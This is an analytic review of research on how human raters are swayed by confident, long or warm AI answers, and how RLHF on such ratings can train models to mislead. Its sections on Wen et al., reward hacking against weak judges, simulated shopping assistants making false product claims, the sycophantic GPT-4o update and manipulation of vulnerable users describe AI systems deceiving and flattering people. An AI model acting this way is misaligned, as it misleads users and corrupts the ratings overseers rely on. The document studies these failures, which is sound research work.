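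Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine playing a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent called Marvin. For each of 106 questions, participants saw only the beginning of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90 percent of the time when it sounded certain, and about as often when it began with a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

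Participants never saw the answers, so only the wording could affect their choices. This design isolates the effect of hedging better than most experiments do, but it also exaggerates how much people normally rely on hedges. Minzner's objection to lie-detection experiments applies here too, because people will rely on manner if they have almost nothing else to judge by.

Another 75 people played 50 rounds with complete answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer themselves. When Marvin sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, players made the correct choice 97 percent of the time.

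Marvin's early overconfidence continued to hurt players' choices after its wording became reliable. In one group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and players relied on these 73 percent of the time. They made the right choice in 76 percent of the early rounds and only 86 percent of the later ones. In another group, Marvin hedged on five right answers instead. Those players made the right choice in 66 percent of the early rounds but 98 percent of the later ones. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so the averages may be somewhat too high.

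The players had advantages that most raters lack. They saw the result of every decision, and their score depended on it. A rater who approves a confident wrong answer usually doesn't learn that it was wrong.

### Longer explanations and higher trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI model's answer was right. Each participant saw answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o for 40 questions, which were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

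The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating how often the right one received the higher estimate. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Participants scored about 0.6 when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so those probabilities contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

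In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34, while the shortest version had 9 and gave no reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling which were right, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the versions that gave no reasons. The statistical test gave moderate evidence that length made no difference to this ability.

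Hosking and colleagues also found that raters gave higher scores to longer answers, until repetition became a problem. But a longer answer to an open question can be more useful. Steyvers and colleagues asked only how likely an answer was to be correct, so their participants had no such reason to reward length.

Participants also became more confident as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure." In the subset of cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who react strongly to tone can therefore make good judgments about a well-calibrated model and poor ones about an overconfident model.

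The instructions to sound unsure sometimes changed the reasoning too. For a physics question about two carts that stick together after a collision, the unsure version suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions. A reader could lose confidence because of that bad reasoning as well as the cautious tone.

Participants were not supposed to look up the trivia answers, and most knew too little to correct the academic ones. When they rejected the model's choice on a multiple-choice question, they chose the correct answer 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions. They also received a fixed payment. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how people judge answers they can't check, but not to how they would do with time, search tools and a reason to use them.

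### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

A cleaner way to study tone is to keep the claims the same and change only how confident they sound. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) swapped words such as "might" and "definitely" at random, independently of whether the explanation contained an error. Researchers can also leave the answer unchanged and attach a separate indicator of confidence.

Most of the indicators in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) were of this second kind, such as a percentage or a label. The researchers paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. People rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate, with an average of 3.77 compared with 3.62 for low-confidence answers, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. After participants learned which answers were right, their trust fell more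 if they had seen high confidence. Mock jurors reacted similarly in Tenney's experiments when a confident witness made a mistake.

Because that effect is small, tone may not explain all of the much larger gap that Hosking and colleagues found. But raters can ignore a label next to an answer more easily than assertive wording throughout it.

Hedges had a much larger effect in a puzzle task. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI model tried to place the right one. Participants judged whether the model had succeeded. When they saw only the model's usual message, they accepted 78 percent of the wrong placements and could not tell correct placements from wrong ones at all.

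Describing the piece precisely and hedging on wrong placements cut acceptance of those placements to 36 percent, while participants still accepted 74 percent of the right ones. The placements were the same in every version, so the improvement came from the messages. But the researchers already knew which placements were wrong when they added the hedges. When they instead added hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high, participants did not make better decisions. They followed hedges whether or not they were well placed, much as people did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

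Misleading answers may also be more persuasive when the model rates them as easier to defend. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models rate how firmly they could defend each of their answers. Student volunteers, who did not see these ratings, then read pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt. In 78 percent of the pairs, the students said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher rating.

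A model's rating of how well it can defend an answer also depends on the answer's coherence and reasoning, so the students may have been choosing the better argument rather than the more confident tone, as Asad and colleagues recognize. The distinction matters little to someone trying to avoid bad advice, since both answers in each pair were misleading.

A short conversation with an AI assistant can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered survey questions and then discussed some of them with an AI assistant for a little over a minute on average. On the final questions, their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 percent, while their accuracy went from 50 to 47 percent.

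The researchers had told the assistant which side to argue, sometimes the false one, so the lack of improvement partly reflects the design. They also chose final questions on which participants had felt unsure, so some of the rise in confidence may just be a return to a more typical level. Even so, participants ended up about three-quarters sure of answers that were right less than half the time.

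Raters can prefer one manner over another even when a question has no factual answer. In the opinion discussions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an "objective" version of an assistant lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, with average satisfaction of 3.76 versus 4.41 and average trust of 3.73 versus 4.26. The ordinary assistant also had higher averages than two deliberately flattering versions, so more flattery did not always bring higher ratings here. The results suggest that a satisfaction score partly measures whether people enjoyed the assistant's manner.

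### Expectations about the model

People's ratings of a model can also be affected by what they hear about it before using it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a page describing their model's abilities. The description was accurate for a third of them, while another third read about a stronger model from the same company and the rest read about a weaker one.

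Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. Participants then worked with the model to produce an image, a job-application message and humorous acronyms, with a $10 bonus for the best result on each task. Afterward, the two groups' opinions were closer but still differed.

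Participants produced better work with a stronger model, but the descriptions had no significant effect on quality. The quality of a participant's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed (standardized effects of −0.01 and 0.11). Opinions improved when the model exceeded expectations and when people came to feel more capable of doing the tasks with it. These relationships were fairly strong, with standardized effects between 0.36 and 0.50.

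Imprecise measurement may partly explain the weak link with quality. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such noisy scores can hide a moderate relationship, although they were good enough to pick out the stronger models. The link with expectations may also look stronger than it is, because the two questions overlap. Someone who has just said that a model exceeded their expectations is likely to raise their opinion of it.

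Morabito and colleagues argue that the same problem affects the preference data behind public leaderboards. But their participants thought they knew which model they were using, and they rated a whole working session. In a blind comparison of two answers, a model's reputation can influence the vote only if the rater recognizes the model by its writing style.

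## What happens when models are trained on these ratings?

If raters overlook confident mistakes, training on their ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Researchers have shown this with AI judges and simulated users. The best-known study to test it on people had serious faults in its training setup, and the researchers who found those faults did not repeat its human tests.

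### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish true correctness, human approval and the trained reward, which a single score can conflate. True correctness is what developers want. Human approval is a person's judgment of an answer, made in limited time. The trained reward is the score from an automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model, and it is the only one of the three that training responds to. Approval differs from correctness when raters miss errors, and the trained reward reproduces many of their mistakes.

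In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically how a bias in human ratings grows when a model is trained on them. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, but their central result holds for any trait, including assertiveness.

Suppose a model phrases half its answers assertively and half cautiously, and both kinds are equally accurate. Raters who compare the two pick the assertive answer 60 percent of the time. A reward model that fits those choices will score assertive answers about 0.41 points higher. In an idealized version of RLHF,

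odds of an assertive answer after training = odds before × e^(*β* × score gap)

where *β* is how hard training pushes toward high scores. With a gap of 0.41, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds by 1.5. The share of assertive answers rises from 50 to 60 percent when *β* is 1, to 88 percent when it is 5, and to 98 percent when it is 10. The raters' mild preference has become a nearly universal habit, and the answers are no more accurate than before.

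The same mathematics implies that training has little to amplify if the original model almost never shows the trait. Strong objections can also limit a bias, because they count for more than mild preferences. If raters favor the assertive answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs but reject it 98 to 2 in a tenth, the average score gap turns slightly against assertiveness. An error therefore limits the bias much more when almost every rater notices it than when few do.

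Shapira and colleagues also tested existing reward models. For prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased agreement with the wrong answer on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The proofs assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, so they predict the direction of a change better than its size.

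### Testing trained models on people

Wen and colleagues showed people a model's answers from before and after RLHF and measured how often they could tell whether the answers were correct. In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

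The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reading task in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

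The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. Each task used 250 questions. The raters did not know which model produced an answer. Unlike Hosking's raters, they earned more for correct decisions.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
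| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates in each comparison are based on the same questions. In the first setup, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

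Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. The raters did not try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more believable. One rater said they agreed because of economic statistics in a fabricated quotation. The wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones.

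Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and showed people a smaller set of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story they were about. So it could reward correct answers only by luck, though it could still reward arguments that sounded plausible.

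The model in training also had too little information, because the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough to settle the question. In their own run of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. A model that can't find the answer and isn't rewarded for finding it can learn little except how to argue.

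They then fixed these faults for the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original study.

A further run kept the newer model and the reasoning but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the reward did not rise while accuracy fell, the pattern that had worried the original researchers. The missing story therefore can't be the only cause of that pattern, although in their summary Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing information.

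The researchers did not repeat the human study with the corrected model, so nobody knows how convincing its remaining mistakes are. Suppose they became as persuasive as those in the original experiment, where the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. Out of every 100 answers, people would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterward. They would be misled less often overall, but each mistake would be harder to catch.

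The original authors stand by their interpretation. They reply that popular training software commonly shortens long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also see the difference between intended and unintended deception as a matter of degree.

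The reply is partly right, because nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes. But the raters had the passage and could search it for a quotation, which the reward model could not. The paper also presents its setup as standard practice and does not discuss the shortened stories. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but a reader could not have worked out the problem from this, because the appendix also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, and that model did receive part of it.

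The criticism applies less to the programming result, because a program either passes the two simple tests or fails them, and the reward can be determined without a story. However, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could push a model toward dense code that people struggle to read. They did not retrain the programming model without these limits, so it is unknown how much the limits matter.

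### When the judge has all the information

A weak judge can make mistakes even when it has the full solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Google model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and its full solution, and could solve about two-thirds of such problems on its own. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in training.

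Accuracy rose at first to a peak of about 73 percent. It then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and not known when to stop training. The judge was an AI model, so the experiment can't show how quickly people would be fooled.

Other experiments have looked at advice that users can't check. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see each product's features while the shopper could not. A larger language model played the shopper and chose which of two conversations it preferred. As training went on, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell, until they would have been better off buying nothing.

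When Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. A similar delay would help human raters only where the consequences of an answer appear soon enough, or where someone can simulate them well.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the trained assistants claimed. When an assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature the shopper wanted, claims that the product had it rose from 20.9 percent before training to 84.5 percent afterward. When the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The assistant's claims had become less tied to its own probability estimates, and those estimates suggested that it had not become more confused about the products.

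These percentages come from small models in a setting that rewarded false optimism, with a language model in place of human raters. They show what training can do under those conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often commercial assistants mislead people.

### Reward models that mark down a hedge

Reward models often give an answer a lower score just because it admits doubt. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. Models also stated high confidence more uniformly after RLHF than before it.

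In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in five reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. All five scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

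Human raters are a likely source of this penalty, because Zhou and colleagues found a bias against hedges in preference data, but neither Leng's nor Fein's study traces it to particular raters. Even if raters had good reason to mark down the hedged answers they saw, a reward model that learns to penalize hedging in general will also penalize it in correct answers.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each score during training:

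adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − *average*) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, *average* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90 percent confidence adds 0.8 to an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 from one that scores one point below.

With a Llama 3 model that answered directly, this second correction narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on all six tests, compared with ordinary RLHF. On a test of common-sense questions, the gap fell from 17 to 5 percentage points, and accuracy did not fall. On mathematics problems, the gap was still 80 points. The model's stated confidence also remained a poor guide to which of its answers were right, scoring below 0.6 on every test on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correction mostly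 lowered the model's stated confidence overall, which helps users decide how far to trust it in general but not which answers to check.

Both corrections also treat a high score, or a rater's choice, as a sign that an answer is good. If raters chose a polished wrong answer, the corrected training will still encourage the model to be confident about it.

Fein and colleagues compare a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, find the direction in which the two differ, and remove the component along that direction before the model calculates a score. This reduced the penalty on hedges in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent. The corrected models tended to favor plain answers on questions they could answer and hedged ones on questions they got wrong.

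The right strength for the correction varies between reward models. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where half strength did no harm. A developer needs questions with known answers to choose the strength. Fein and colleagues did not train a model on the corrected hedging scores, so it is unknown whether such a model would hedge in the right places.

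The method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models scored agreement higher between 24 and 63 percent of the time, even on questions they otherwise scored correctly. Removing the matching component also reduced agreement with users who were right. Efforts to remove a bias can also overshoot. Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to eliminate the preference for long answers, now tend to give lower scores to long correct ones.

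### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

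Most of OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. It finished the release on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much focus on short-term feedback.

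The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If a model has learned to win approval, its approval score will rise whether or not its answers are better. The same problem arises whenever a developer trains and tests a model on similar human ratings.

This case involved users rather than paid raters. A user who presses thumbs-up is often reacting to a response about their own plans or beliefs, with no instructions to check anything. A paid rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question and has less reason to enjoy the flattery. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. By that reasoning, votes on sites such as Chatbot Arena resemble user feedback more than paid rating.

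Training on user feedback can also teach a model to treat people differently. In simulations reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2 percent of the total, and behaved appropriately with the rest. An average rating would hardly reveal this. In their critique of Wen's study, Carroll and co-authors accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They dispute only how strongly models respond to that incentive in ordinary training on paid raters' judgments.

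OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake. It has no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes, which included memory and fresher data. The episode is good evidence that a major developer released a model that favored pleasing users over candor, but weaker evidence of how much each part of the training contributed.

### What is established and what is only plausible

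There is good evidence for each individual step. Raters miss errors in confident answers, reward models give hedged answers lower scores than otherwise identical ones, and training against a judge that makes mistakes can raise the reward while accuracy falls. It is also well established that a developer who looks only at approval may not notice the drop in accuracy.

It is plausible, but not established, that paid raters' preference for confidence has made today's commercial models more misleading. Developers combine human ratings with other rewards, including some for correctness, which may outweigh the raters' bias on questions with checkable answers. The bias can influence models more on questions without checkable answers, where researchers also find it hardest to measure.

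A convincing test would train a current model, give the same complete information to the raters, the reward model and the model in training, and then have new people judge the trained model's answers in a fixed amount of time. The easiest way to start would be to repeat the programming half of Wen's study with complete problem descriptions and without the tight length limit.

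## Where does the comparison between witnesses and models hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds better between raters and jurors, who have similar problems and make similar mistakes, than between models and witnesses. Most of a model's errors are not lies, and its developer can change how it sounds. Its confidence may also be a better or worse guide to accuracy than a witness's, depending on the model and the task.

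### What jurors and raters have in common

Jurors and raters can immediately tell how a statement sounds but not whether it is true, and they rarely learn whether they judged correctly. Both also favor confident statements. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even if the recommendations were wrong. When it expressed low confidence, they tended to reject even correct ones. They also considered the system more useful when its confidence was high. A juror only has to decide whether to believe a witness, while a rater often scores how helpful an answer is. Confidence can therefore raise an answer's score both by leading the rater to overlook errors and by making the answer seem more useful.

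### Mistakes that are not lies

The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives two possible reasons why a model sounds sure of a wrong answer. The model may not detect that the answer is wrong, like an honest but mistaken eyewitness. Or it may have some indication that the answer is doubtful and give it anyway, because its training rewarded pleasing people. The second case is closer to lying, since a liar knows the truth and tries to hide it. An example is the shopping assistants that claimed features their own information ruled out.

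A 2025 Carnegie Mellon comparison, described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, suggests that chatbots often fail to recognize their mistakes. Trent Cash and colleagues tested people and four chatbots on tasks such as trivia, football predictions and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both people and chatbots tended to overestimate beforehand how well they would do. Afterward, people lowered their estimates, but the chatbots generally did not. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. A model trained to please might also exaggerate its score, so the result doesn't rule out the second explanation.

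People's 54 percent accuracy at detecting lies is a poor guide to how well raters can catch a model's errors. Research on honest eyewitnesses is a better one.

The share of false statements also differs. Most lie-detection experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, whereas a model's error rate depends heavily on the task. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured error rates from 4 to 35 percent for ordinary models on four sets of questions. Suppose raters accept 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. If 4 percent of the answers are wrong, about 3 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong. If 35 percent are wrong, that figure rises to about 26 percent, although the raters are equally skilled in both cases.

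### Text that a rater can reread

Readers of a written answer can't see a face or hear a voice. They lose some misleading cues, such as averted eyes, but also some useful ones. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, told Bittel that a furrowed brow or a slow reply can reveal a person's doubt, and that people have fewer such cues with AI. Losing the slow reply probably matters more, because hesitation before answering is somewhat related to accuracy, while facial behavior adds little to what people can learn from a witness's words.

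Raters can also reread a sentence, check a calculation or look up a source, while jurors usually have to rely on the evidence the lawyers present. This may be the raters' biggest advantage, but it helps only if they use it. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look up facts, and the raters still missed most of the factual errors in the authoritative answers.

### How well does a model's stated confidence predict accuracy?

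When researchers ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, the number usually contains some information about whether the answer is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, and their average accuracy was 79 percent. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A confident answer is therefore most misleading on hard questions, where a rater is also least likely to spot the error.

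One of the tests, LifeEval, varied the difficulty precisely. Researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the real probability from US government life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2 percent for the one-year range, where the real probability was 9.6 percent, and 80.5 percent for the 20-year range, where the real probability was 92.0 percent.

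Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Their average confidence was 53.5 percent, almost equal to the real probability of 54.2 percent. But LifeEval makes the difficulty of each question unusually clear, because a one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year range. An ordinary question contains no such sign that a model has learned a date wrongly.

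A model's confidence can also help predict whether its answer is right while overstating how likely that is. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in their training data. When the three best models were completely confident, they were right about 80 to 86 percent of the time. For two of them, GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. By that estimate, when these two were 90 percent confident, they were right only 55 to 61 percent of the time, not much better than guessing.

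People answering the same kind of question expected to be right 70 percent of the time but were right 66 percent. Seeing a model's answer improved their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose even more. When Sun and colleagues also displayed the model's confidence, people became more overconfident without becoming significantly more accurate.

Confidence can be about right on average and still be little help in deciding which answers to trust. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) reports an early part of the Carnegie Mellon project, in which ChatGPT's average confidence in its predictions of football games was about right and people were slightly underconfident. Yet neither ChatGPT's confidence nor people's was much help in telling which predictions would come true.

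These models all predate the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The improvement among reasoning models suggests that newer models may state their confidence more accurately, at least when asked for a number.

### Do assertive wording, hedges and length predict accuracy?

UC Irvine (2025) noted that chatbots did not automatically indicate how confident they were. Raters therefore usually see no confidence percentage and have to judge confidence from the wording, which is a weaker guide.

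Researchers often compare the wording of a model's answer with the model's internal confidence, which they estimate from the probabilities it assigns to words or from how consistently it repeats an answer when asked again. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) instead asked GPT-4 to score its own uncertainty when judging whether political statements were true, and adjusted the scores using questions with known answers. The correlation between the resulting certainty scores and how assertive GPT-4's explanations of its judgments sounded was only 0.3.

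In a survey, 467 people rated the assertiveness of similar explanations, and their ratings correlated even less with the model's certainty (0.145). But Ghafouri and colleagues had rewritten many of these explanations to sound more or less assertive, which would weaken any natural connection. The correlation of 0.3 is therefore the better estimate of how closely the assertiveness of an unedited explanation matches the model's certainty.

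Hedges have a similar weakness in newer models. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. They then measured the average internal confidence behind each hedge by checking how often a model's other answers to the same question contradicted the hedged sentence.

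Within one kind of task, a hedge meant roughly the same level of confidence each time. GPT-5's internal confidence differed from the usual level for that hedge by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan used the level from one task to predict confidence in another, the average error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its different hedges also stood for very similar levels of confidence.

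Raters can learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses. The models' rankings of their expressions seemed fairly consistent across tasks when sentences with no hedge were included. When the researchers left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. The results of *Wrong with Confidence* suggest that even the presence of a hedge may reveal little.

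The written reasoning that some models produce before answering can be misleading too. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how decisive this reasoning sounded, again from 0 to 1. A small DeepSeek model's reasoning sounded about as decisive on average on legal questions (0.67) as on a very hard expert exam (0.68), although the model answered 76 percent of the legal questions correctly and only 6 percent of the exam questions.

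A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so wording that perfectly matches its internal confidence would not guarantee accuracy. One prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) offers a model up to 12 points for confidence scores that match its internal certainty, whether or not its statements are correct. Such scores could help raters notice when a model is guessing, but not when it has learned something false and is confident in it.

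Length is a valid cue, but a very weak one. Ibrahim and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters was associated with a drop of 0.32 percentage points in the error rate, after allowing for differences between models and tasks. An answer 500 characters longer would be wrong about 1.6 percentage points less often, which is far too little to justify how heavily Wu and Aji's crowd workers penalized brevity. Padding an answer wouldn't make it more accurate, even if longer answers are right slightly more often.

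### A manner that the developer can change

A lawyer can help a witness sound more confident, but a developer can change the tone of every answer a model gives. Developers can also compare several versions of a model and release the one that people rate highest. Courts don't choose witnesses this way, and the closest parallel is an expert whom lawyers keep hiring because juries believe them.

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on the rewritten responses. The training increased the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap in error rate between the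 warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

The training process itself probably did not cause the higher error rates. When the researchers trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same responses, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those tests could have missed the increase in errors.

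In this experiment, a warmer tone was a sign of lower accuracy, though people may well trust friendlier answers more. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' accuracy, not which answers people preferred, so the study doesn't show that raters would reward the less accurate versions. Instructing three of the models to be warmer, without retraining them, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the losses were smaller and less consistent. Rewarding accuracy along with warmth might avoid the problem, but the researchers did not test this.

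Raters who learn to interpret one model's manner may misjudge the next, since a hedge could signal likely error in one release but not in another. But developers can also make a model's confidence more informative, for example by training it to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, which nobody can do so directly with a witness's memory.

### Do people read confidence differently in a machine?

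People tend to think a machine is more confident than a person who behaves in the same way. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) demonstrated this in a series of experiments. In the first, 113 people watched a person and a robot choose which of two grainy images contained a striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times from the same human data. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46 on a scale from 0 to 100.

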